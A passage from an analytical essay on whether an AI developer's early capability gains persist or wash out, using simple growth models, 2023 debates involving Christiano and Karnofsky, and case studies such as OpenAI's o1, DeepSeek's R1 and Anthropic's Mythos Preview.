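Karnofsky's main objection was that launching a product earlier does not mean advanced AI will arrive earlier by the same amount. The commenter replied that advanced AI should, if anything, arrive earlier by more than the months gained at launch, because an early product attracts investment and talent sooner and increases demand for chips, and better AI then speeds up AI research.

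Under the mathematical model, the months gained by an early release seem closer to an upper bound on the total shift in the frontier, unless the launch also changes how fast the field moves afterwards. Launching a finished AI model three months early does not move the frontier that day, because the developer already had the capability. The launch moves it later by attracting money, people and ideas, and if each of those arrives three months sooner, the total shift is three months. Karnofsky made the same point without the mathematics. He expected nearly all of these events to happen at some stage before advanced AI arrived, and he could not see how moving them all by three months would move the outcome by more than three.

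Karnofsky gave reasons to expect that an earlier ChatGPT release would speed up AI progress by much less than the full three months. The companies that mattered most were already working on language models and had enough money to go at nearly full speed in the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research and training would have continued, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Politicians would also have started paying attention later, so an early release may have brought forward regulation as well as investment.

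### When the shift could exceed the original jump

For dates to move by more than m, the field has to progress faster at the same level of capability than it would have done without the developer. Suppose that after a jump worth m months, progress at every level becomes faster by a fraction r. A milestone originally due in T months then arrives after:

(T − m) / (1 + r) months

If a six-month jump comes with a lasting 5% increase in the rate of progress, a milestone due in 36 months arrives 7.4 months early. With a 10% increase, it arrives 8.7 months early. A milestone ten years away arrives more than 11 months early with the 5% increase. Given enough time, a small change in the rate can therefore matter more than the jump itself. But if the success frightened governments into rules that made progress a sixth slower, the slowdown would cancel the jump, and the milestone due in 36 months would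 still arrive in month 36.

Each kind of reaction could simply bring later events forward, which helps to preserve the original gain, or it could change the growth rate.

| Reaction | Brings later events forward | Changes the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Rivals adopt a method sooner | A serious company enters that would never have existed |
| Talent | Researchers join the field sooner | People join who would have had other careers |
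| Revenue and investment | The next training run gets its funding sooner | Investors fund AI more generously at every level of capability |
| Pressure to release | Products come out sooner | Companies permanently spend less time on testing |
| AI doing AI research | Automated research starts sooner | Developers learn to get more research out of equally capable AI |

One argument from the commenter who made the 2023 estimate supports a lasting gain. An extra leading company shows that newcomers can compete, which makes further investors and founders more likely to try. If some of them would otherwise never have tried, the field has more people and money from then on. But if the new companies mostly hire researchers from existing companies and outbid them for the same chips, they add little to the total, and the growth rate hardly changes.

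AI systems doing AI research are the channel most likely to produce a large change. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR thinks they already account for much of Anthropic's recent increase in speed. But this feedback does not necessarily increase the shift. If every developer would hand research over to AI at the same level of capability, the feedback is already part of f, as in the C² example. A developer that reaches that level six months early then brings the whole faster phase forward by six months.

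The shift grows only if the developer makes AI better at research than its general capability would suggest. For example, the developer might train models specifically to run experiments, or work out how to organise thousands of AI agents on one project, when nobody else would have tried for years. If others would have done the same a year later, the higher growth rate lasts only for that year. A 10% increase would then add about 1.2 months to the original gain, after which the shift would stop growing.

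## The case that part of the gain persists

In the Jones model, a gain lasts only to the extent that it makes research compute arrive earlier. On the third view, an early success does make chips, money and people arrive earlier, but by fewer months than the success itself came early. The gain therefore shrinks for a while and then levels off above zero.

### Half a year for every year

In a 2023 discussion under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look a year better now would bring very powerful AI about half a year sooner. He called it "a really strong bet" that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, but treated the size of the effect as an open question.

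His reason was that other processes also drive progress. Investors scale up their spending, chips improve, people train for the field, and companies build products. All of these speed up when AI looks better, but they still take time, so they happen less than a year sooner.

Christiano also guessed that research on capabilities makes up less than 30% of everything that brings powerful AI closer. If the share is exactly 30%, and the total acceleration is a weighted average across the inputs, research that comes a year early contributes 0.3 years. To reach his estimate of half a year, the other inputs would have to come about three and a half months early. On this crude calculation, his estimate already includes a substantial reaction from investors, chip makers and everyone else.

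He also thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, the world might have reached its 2023 level of AI in 2018. The ten-year gain would have shrunk to five years, because the field would already have made the easy discoveries and been paying for larger training runs. This example matches his estimate of one half but adds little independent support, because both come from his intuition.

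Conjecture replied that Christiano treated the current approach to AI as inevitable. In its view, the success of GPT-2 and GPT-3 committed the field to ever larger general-purpose language models, and without them researchers might have taken a quite different path. If so, an early GPT-3 would have changed which systems people built as well as when they built them, and measuring its effect only in months would leave out much of it. This objection is weaker for gains made now, because every leading company has already chosen the same path.

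### Which gains fade fastest

Christiano applied different fractions to different kinds of progress. He expected a gain to fade quickly if it came from a fairly obvious idea that took little time to implement, such as RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting. He thought that if developers had somehow missed either one, they would have made up the loss soon after it began to matter, or skipped straight to something more sophisticated.

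He had some evidence in the case of chain-of-thought prompting. He said that several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He attributed the technique's slow spread to limited access to GPT-3 as well as the weakness of early models.

RLHF is a harder case. One critic pointed out that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities-focused company that had set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano answered that the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway, and that training on well-written conversations would have had a very similar effect.

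Chips are at the other extreme, because a company can copy a training method in weeks but a new chip factory takes years to build. Christiano thought that a day of progress gained through more or better chips would bring powerful AI forward by well over a day. He reasoned that if everything came a day early, powerful AI would come exactly a day early, so the effects of the different kinds of progress must average out to one day. If a day gained through software brings powerful AI forward by less than a day, a day gained through hardware must bring it forward by more.

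### Progress stored up in neglected work

The amount of money already going into an area also matters. Christiano's main example was language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they put only millions into agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, he expected a large overhang to build up, where a small additional investment could greatly improve AI at any time. He compared this to dry tinder, because once agents looked profitable, investment would rise sharply and researchers would quickly make all the easy improvements.

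Making some of those improvements early leaves fewer of them for the rush. Christiano guessed that each day of progress gained through better agents would reduce later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to any figure from zero to 0.9 days. His guess implies that half of the gain persists, and his range implies that between 10% and 100% does.

The same reasoning applies to spending on chips that already exist. If AI companies bought every available chip this year, they could train much larger models next year. The next increase would have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, to produce more, and the one after that for new factories. Better chips and extra factories add to the supply that early buying uses up.

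Agents did take off quickly. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed 380 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. Requests in which the model called an outside tool accounted for almost none of the tokens in 2024 and roughly half by April 2026. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global use and probably attracts an unusual number of software developers. The rise fits Christiano's prediction of a rush, but it doesn't show whether more work on agents in 2023 would have made the rush slower. Work on agents also attracts investment to AI in general, as Christiano acknowledged, and that effect need not fade.

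### A model with two rates

Christiano gave no equations for his estimate. The model below is only an illustration of the idea, and none of the participants in the 2023 discussion proposed it. Let u be the number of months by which capability is ahead of where it would have been without the developer, and let w be the same number for the inputs, meaning chips, money and trained people taken together:

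du/dt = −p(u − w)

dw/dt = s(u − w)

Both equations depend on the gap u − w. While capability is further ahead than the inputs that support it, it slips back towards them at the yearly rate p. Meanwhile the inputs move forward, because people react to the better AI, and s is the rate at which they do so. (In the earlier extension of the Jones model, s stood for a fixed number of months. Here it is a rate, and the inputs come forward gradually.)

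At the start, capability jumps ahead by m months and the inputs have not yet reacted, so u = m and w = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(u − w)/dt = −(p + s)(u − w)

so the gap shrinks exponentially from m towards zero. The combination s·u + p·w never changes, because the two terms change by equal and opposite amounts. It starts at s·m. In the end u and w are equal, so (s + p)·u = s·m, and the gain settles at

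final gain = m · s/(s + p)

After T years, the months still present are

u = m · [ s/(s + p) + (p/(s + p)) · e^(−(p + s)T) ]

If s = 0, nobody brings any inputs forward and the whole gain washes out. If p = 0, capability never slips back and the whole gain persists. If s = p, half the gain persists, which is Christiano's estimate.

In a worked example, the initial gain is six months, with p = 0.46 and s = 0.23 a year. The value of p is λg from the Jones model, with λ = 0.5 and research compute growing 2.5-fold a year. The value of s is invented. At first, the capability gain shrinks by about 2.8 months a year, while the inputs move earlier by about 1.4 months a year. About 4.0 months of the gain remain after one year and 2.5 after three, and the gain eventually settles at 2 months. The table compares this case with others.

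| p | s | Months left after 1 year | After 3 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.23 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.46 | 0.46 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3 |
| 0 | any | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Christiano's estimate of one half fits both the third and fourth rows, but the difference between them matters a lot to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years. In the fourth row, more than three quarters of the gain remains after three years. An estimate of the final share therefore also needs an estimate of how quickly the gain shrinks to that share.

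The model also covers the opposite case, in which chips and money arrive six months early but capability is initially unchanged. With the same rates as in the worked example, capability is two months ahead after one year, 3.5 months ahead after three years, and eventually four months ahead. At every date, this gain and the one in the example add up to six months, so bringing both capability and inputs forward by six months keeps capability six months ahead. Christiano's point about averages works the same way.

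The model treats all inputs as one, although investors can react within days and factories take years. It also assumes that other people can see the gain. If a developer keeps its advance secret, rivals and investors can't react, and s stays close to zero until they find out. The value of p also depends on how fast compute is growing. If compute stopped growing after the first year of the worked example, p would fall to zero and the gain would stay at four months. Finally, the model can't produce a gain larger than m, because it leaves out any lasting change in the field's growth rate.

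### Whether closing an overhang early is harmless

If early progress uses up an overhang, a researcher could defend much capabilities work by arguing that it makes later progress slower and less abrupt. Conjecture objected that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering a new capability, because both give developers better systems sooner. It added that nobody knows in advance which capabilities are safe in which models, so each advance carries some chance of catastrophe.

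The commenter who imagined the research button applied the same conditions to overhangs: closing one early is clearly good only if someone would have closed it anyway and nothing else speeds up as a result. The commenter added that the overhang must not be the only thing standing between the field and advanced AI. Since people can rarely be sure of all this, the commenter thought it prudent to leave the overhang alone.

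In the two-rate model, requiring that nothing else speeds up means setting s to zero, which is hard to believe after ChatGPT. The requirement about the last obstacle concerns how much time the gain has to fade. With the rates from the worked example, 4.8 of the six months remain after half a year. If the dangerous system arrives immediately after the jump, all six remain, whatever p and s are.

Another participant replied that nobody in the debate considered faster progress good in itself. Everyone agreed that it leaves less time for safety research, the participant said, and the slower progress later was a benefit to weigh against that harm. This participant found it very strange to rule out any action with a bad effect, however large its good effects. The commenter then withdrew the stronger claim but still thought the harm was usually much larger than the benefit. The commenter argued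 that because capabilities work brings money and prestige, people should be suspicious of arguments that happen to permit it.

The objection works against the claim that closing an overhang early does no harm, but Christiano claimed only that slower progress later "claws back a lot of the apparent costs". He thought that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful overall. By his estimate, half of the acceleration persists, and his judgement of the harm also depends on how much more he values time close to the arrival of dangerous AI than time now.

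The commenter's suspicion of convenient arguments is reasonable, but it applies to the choice of p and s as much as to the conclusion. A developer that wants to justify its work can assume that its gains fade quickly and that nobody reacts to them, and its critics can just as easily assume the reverse.

### What would reveal the two rates

A single observation can't determine both rates, s and p. The share of the gain that finally remains depends only on the ratio of s to p, while how fast the gain approaches that share depends on their sum. Watching the frontier for a year wouldn't help much either, because the gains in the first and third rows of the table differ by only 0.4 months after one year, or about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its recent pace. After three years they differ by about two points, but by then other developers will have made many breakthroughs.

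Measuring the reactions directly is more promising. To estimate p, we need to know how much faster methods improve when developers have more research compute. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without revealing much, including how fast their methods are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most useful case would be a company whose research compute suddenly doubled while little else changed. The resulting speedup in its methods would give λ, and multiplying λ by the growth rate of compute would give p. Public data are a poor substitute. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, but that series concerns a very small model and mixes the effects of many inputs.

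To estimate s, we need to know how much earlier chips and people arrive after a surprising success. Christiano suggested describing a launch's effect as an amount of investment brought forward by a length of time, instead of treating all the money as new. In his 2023 exchange about Anthropic, Karnofsky said investment might depend mainly on how impressive AI visibly is or, once a product has caused enough excitement, only on how quickly money and talent can enter the field. He guessed that the truth lay between the two.

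Share prices give a first indication. Borri and colleagues ranked companies by their exposure to AI, measured by how closely their share prices follow growth in AI use. Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after standard adjustments. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect. Investors evidently react to advances at the frontier. However, the 0.9% figure is only weakly significant, and the exposed companies are often retailers, so a rise in their share prices does not necessarily fund any chip purchases.

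Money also has to become usable computing power. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, investment buys compute, but large deployments cost more than individual chip purchases would suggest because they need infrastructure and face supply-chain bottlenecks. Bringing investment forward by three months may bring compute forward by much less. Records of chip orders and factory plans from just before and after a surprising release would therefore be better evidence about s than share prices are.

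Past interruptions in other technologies are another kind of evidence. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology and progress then caught up with its old trend, and found no good example. In the two-rate model, this could mean that p is small, or that s is large and the inputs also fell behind during the pause. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because, according to AI Impacts, a ban would drive away investors and talent and reduce demand for AI chips.

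The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years, almost back to the old trend. Aircraft makers had developed the jet engine in the meantime and would have done so even if nobody had been racing cars, so s was practically zero. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for its most important chips, so their makers would be affected if AI development stopped.

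## How fast rivals catch up, and what catching up shows

Rivals now match most leading models within months. They could catch up this quickly because they were already about to make the same advance, or because they copied something they would otherwise have built much later. People who expect a leader's acceleration to wash out often infer the first explanation and conclude that the leader contributed little.

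### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. By Epoch AI's count, 17 models took the lead between then and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the contrast could mean either that GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out or that competition has become much fiercer since.

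The lead passed between companies fewer than the 17 times that The Decoder says it "changed hands". Epoch AI counted models, and companies often replaced their own record-holders. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 12, 2024, and its o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days before Google DeepMind overtook it. OpenAI led for another five months in 2025 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn.

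Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, even the half point by which GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's best scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23. That three-point gap is about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace.

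All these leads are measured between public releases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model, so release dates can misstate how far ahead a company is.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months using METR's time horizons. The most recent figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on December 3. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model came out.

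Other tests show longer lags. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Tuning to the public questions probably makes followers look closer than they are.

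### What the length of a lead shows

Suppose a leader reaches a capability and its quickest rival matches it L months later. Without the leader, the rival would have had to manage without whatever it learned from the leader's success. It would also have faced less competition for staff and chips. If the same rival would then have been first, the leader's acceleration is

acceleration = L + h − c

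where h is the number of months the rival saved with the leader's help, and c is the number it lost to the leader's competition.

When c is zero, a developer with a two-month lead sped up progress by two months if its rival was about to get there independently, and by 14 months if copying saved the rival a year. In the first case, the gain was small from the start, so whether it persists hardly matters. In the second, the gain has spread to the rival, and the frontier has moved a long way.

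Unless c is large, the lead is only a lower bound on the acceleration, so people are wrong to cite short leads as evidence of a small effect. To find h, we need to know how the rival caught up.

A rival that makes the discovery independently gets nothing from the leader, so h is zero. This is most likely when rivals release similar models close together. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026 with similar cybersecurity scores, which left little time for either company to copy the other's model.

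**Copying a publicly shown result** doesn't require leaked secrets. A company that would have divided its chips among four approaches can put them all into the one that has just worked. International Intrigue quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying around the end of 2024 that it is relatively easy to copy something that you know works. In this case, h is the time the rival would have spent on other approaches or on deciding.

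A rival can also use **distillation**, which means collecting answers from the leader's model and training its own model to give similar ones. This saves much of the work of producing good training examples. The follower mostly acquires abilities that the leader's model already has, so distillation can shorten a lead a great deal without advancing the frontier.

**Staff moves** carry knowledge that companies don't publish, such as which experiments failed. A move helps the new employer but sets back the old one, so the field as a whole may not speed up much. **Published work** gives the method to everyone at once. If nobody else would have found the method for years, h could be years. This may have been true of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

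### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. It disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to train them to reason at length, and that they became more accurate with more training and more time to reason. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the models' full reasoning from users.

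*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a smaller preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024. The full model, R1, followed on January 20, 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper describing the method. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models 130 days earlier, on September 12, so R1 had reached their level.

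The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes a simple procedure. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks the answers. In the simplest case, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Each attempt then gets a score based on how its reward r compares with those of the other 15:

score = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

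If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above zero. An experimental version called R1-Zero learned this way without human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek researchers had published this scoring method in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1. The company also had its own base model to apply it to. This points to independent discovery, because DeepSeek could not have taken the method from o1 before o1 existed. Alibaba and Google were also close, and both released experimental reasoning models before the end of 2024.

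However, a company can have the method without using it on a large scale. R1 is built on a base model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, so its main training run probably happened after o1 came out. Many researchers had experimented with reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, but before o1 no company had released a model that showed how well it could work. OpenAI's success may have persuaded other companies to commit chips and staff to it.

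R1's quick arrival doesn't prove that DeepSeek had started before September. The training that turned the base model into R1 cost only $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 pays for about 12 days on 512 chips. Failed experiments and data preparation would have taken longer, but a company that already had the method and a good base model could have started in September and shown a preview in November.

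Something so cheap was unlikely to go untried for long, which suggests that the acceleration was small. But it was almost as cheap in the spring of 2024, and nobody released such a model then, which suggests that the acceleration was larger.

The clustering of releases after o1 suggests that o1 prompted them. If five rivals were each going to release a similar model independently, at a random time in the two years after o1, the chance that three or more would do so within the first four months would be less than 4%. But something else, such as better base models, might have made the approach practical for everyone at about the same time. Guo and colleagues believe that much of R1's reasoning ability was already latent in the base model, and that the training brought it out.

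OpenAI offered another explanation, telling the Financial Times that it had proof of distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, also spoke of "substantial evidence", but he gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But it acknowledges in the paper that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

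One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out direct copying, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 showed that its training method probably worked well enough without copying. Distillation may have helped the base model, but it is not needed to explain how R1 learned to reason.

Most plausibly, DeepSeek already had most of the tools, and o1 gave it a reason to use them on a large scale. If DeepSeek was already preparing the training run in September, h was close to zero, and o1 brought reasoning models forward by about four months. If DeepSeek would have waited another six months without o1, the acceleration was about ten months. In either case, another rival might have built a reasoning model before DeepSeek did, which would lower the figure. Dated records of when each company first assigned large numbers of chips to reasoning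 training would narrow the range considerably.

Whatever its size, the gain did not stay with OpenAI. The company had kept its method secret, but four months later DeepSeek's R1 paper gave the whole field a working version. In a September 2025 *Nature* article reprinted by Scientific American, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1.

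### Developers that held back

When a leader keeps its system private, rivals can't copy it, so h should be much smaller. Their progress then gives a better idea of what they would have done alone.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, with no Claude product to imitate. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. If Claude had launched in mid-2022, the first hugely popular chatbot might have arrived about five months earlier, assuming the public would have liked Claude as much as ChatGPT.

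This case supports the idea that important advances often don't depend on any one developer, but the two companies were not fully independent. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and both companies used RLHF, which some of those founders had helped develop. OpenAI's quick arrival shows that two closely related teams could build similar products, but it is weaker evidence of how long an unrelated company would have needed.

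Google held back its chatbots for longer. It described one called Meena in January 2020 and a more capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered the public only a limited trial of LaMDA in 2022. It opened its own ChatGPT rival, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's successful launch. Google could move so fast because it had been working on chatbots for years.

ChatGPT brought forward Google's product much more than the underlying technology. Google had kept its chatbots from the general public for almost three years and might have continued for another year or more. Judged only by this earlier work, ChatGPT hardly accelerated Google, but earlier work is better evidence of what a company could build than of when it would have finished or released it.

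Google's caution also led Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on its chatbots, to leave in 2021. They founded Character.AI, which opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Even if OpenAI had waited too, the public would have had a capable chatbot that autumn, though it might have attracted much less attention and investment.

Neither Google nor Anthropic stopped training models. A company that only delays its releases can keep learning from training, as AI Impacts points out, although it gives up revenue and experience with users. Stopping training is riskier, because the company may never make up the lost time.

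### Catching up after a pause

Other technologies offer little evidence of rapid recovery after an interruption. The AI Impacts search, whose closest case was the land speed record, covered 135 sets of cost and production data and 21 case studies of technological progress. The graph of optical cable capacity looked most like a pause followed by a full recovery. Progress slowed, then jumped back to its old trend and stayed on it for at least another decade.

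The pause had a technical cause, however. Most new generations of cable had needed one major change, but this one needed three at once. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed when existing designs approached their limits and sped up when new designs appeared. These cases show that a technology can return to a long-run trend after a slow period, but not what happens when a law, a war or a company's decision stops work that could otherwise have continued.

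Bans are closer to that situation, but the examples are poor. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing methods improved at home and brewers and distillers abroad kept working. AI Impacts found no usable data on production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that costs fell suddenly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly stopped the building of new battleships. The American fleet grew extremely fast after the treaty lapsed in 1936, but the Second World War would have caused rapid growth anyway.

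AI Impacts suggests several reasons why recoveries are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. When scientists ended a temporary ban on certain genetic experiments in 1975, for example, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors may return quickly after a ban, but people who have left for other careers take longer to replace.

These reasons apply to a whole field that stops, but much less to one company that falls behind while others keep working. That company can study rivals' products, read their papers, hire their staff and use the newer chips developed in the meantime. DeepSeek's quick progress after o1 is weak evidence that the whole field would recover quickly from a pause, because a field that stops has no leader to copy. The lack of historical recoveries also doesn't mean a single developer would struggle to catch up.

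## Whether capability jumps are followed by a return to trend

If one developer's success lifts the frontier above its trend, later scores should show whether the gain lasts. The frontier would return to its old trend line if the gain washed out, follow a parallel line above it if the gain fully persisted, and follow a steeper line if progress across the whole field stayed faster.

### How far apart the predictions are

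At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month jump equals seven points. The table shows how many points above its old trend line the frontier would later be. It uses a half-life of 1.5 years for a gain that washes out and p = s = 0.46 for one that half persists, both from earlier examples. The last row adds a 10% faster pace from then on.

| After a six-month jump | At once | After 1 year | After 3 years |
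|---|---|---|---|
| The gain washes out | 7 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Half of it persists | 7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| All of it persists | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All of it persists and the field speeds up | 7 | 8.4 | 11.2 |

After a year, a gain that is washing out and one that persists differ by only 2.6 points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about three points either way, so one year of scores can't reliably distinguish the two. Over longer periods, other breakthroughs make the comparison harder, so in practice the scores show only large jumps and large changes of pace.

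### Reasoning models

The clearest break in the record came with reasoning models in September 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

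The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another had one line for reasoning models and one for all others, and the two could differ in height and slope. A third was a line with at most one bend. The other five steepen continuously, including a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so they judged the curves on models left out of the fit. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated this. The main criterion was the prediction error over the following six months. They also checked whether leaving out some of the data changed the ranking of the curves, and tried four ways of preparing the data, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

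The two separate lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some of the steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fitted it best. One possible reason is that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. They are therefore not independent confirmations, and progress on other kinds of work may have sped up much less.

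In a later fit by Epoch AI, the ECI trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models in mid-September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the old pace of six points a year. By the end of February 2025, when the line for other models ends, the gap had grown to 8.3 points. So the frontier jumped and then improved faster than before, with no sign of a return to the old trend.

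Before this work, Epoch AI had estimated that in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15. If that date were right, reasoning models could not have caused the change. But the early date may come from the method, which fitted a single line that can bend but not jump. The two lines in the later fit cross in February 2024 when extended backwards, so a single line would have to bend around then to reach the later scores.

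The steeper slope could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold only twice, after which its reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as its total training compute. Even then, the frontier would return to its old slope but stay above its old trend line. The ECI showed no such slowdown by November 2026.

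Some smaller rises within the new trend did fade. OpenAI's o1 scored 1.6 points above the trend line in December 2024, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.4 points below the line when it took the record at the end of March. GPT-5.5 Pro was also 1.6 points above the line in April 2026, and by September 1 the frontier was 2.7 points below the line. These look like small wash-outs, but the deviations are within the error of the scores. Luck can also produce this pattern, because a model that scores too high by chance sets a record that takes longer to beat, so progress seems to stall even if it is steady.

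None of this shows how much of the change was due to OpenAI. If progress without o1 had followed the slower line, the frontier would have reached 162.5, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in the spring of 2029. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so OpenAI would have brought that score forward by nearly three years. That is very hard to believe, because DeepSeek was only about four months behind OpenAI.

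A more plausible assumption is that a rival would have started the steeper trend m months later. Suppose also that ordinary improvements made during the wait would still have counted once it began. OpenAI's early start then brings later milestones forward by:

m × (1 − old pace / new pace)

If progress speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year, starting the faster pace four months early brings later milestones forward by 2.3 months, and starting it ten months early brings them forward by 5.7 months. The gain is smaller than the head start because the field would otherwise have kept improving at the slower pace during those months. In this example the gain never fades, but the published scores would look the same if it had.

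### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The company tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. On that scale, Anthropic's earlier models had followed a straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above it.

Anthropic's estimate of how much steeper the line had become depended on where it placed the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

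These estimates differ less when converted into months ahead of the old trend. Opus 4.5 came out 4.4 months before Mythos Preview, and progress at 1.86 times the usual pace over that period puts the new model 3.8 months ahead. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, and progress at 4.28 times the usual pace puts the new model 6.6 months ahead. A single high score can produce almost any slope, depending on when one assumes the rise began, so it is safer to say that Mythos Preview was about four to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

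Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend. This is weak evidence of a wash-out, because Opus 4.7 belongs to a less capable series of models and Anthropic still had Mythos Preview. Nine days was also too short for Mythos Preview to contribute much, although Anthropic's staff had probably used it before the announcement. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers rather than to help from AI, but did not disclose the details.

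People also disagreed about Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills. Some estimated that they were about seven months ahead of trend, while others judged them roughly level with those of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later. Both assessments could be true if OpenAI had also moved well ahead of the old trend. In that case, Anthropic brought this capability forward by little more than 16 days.

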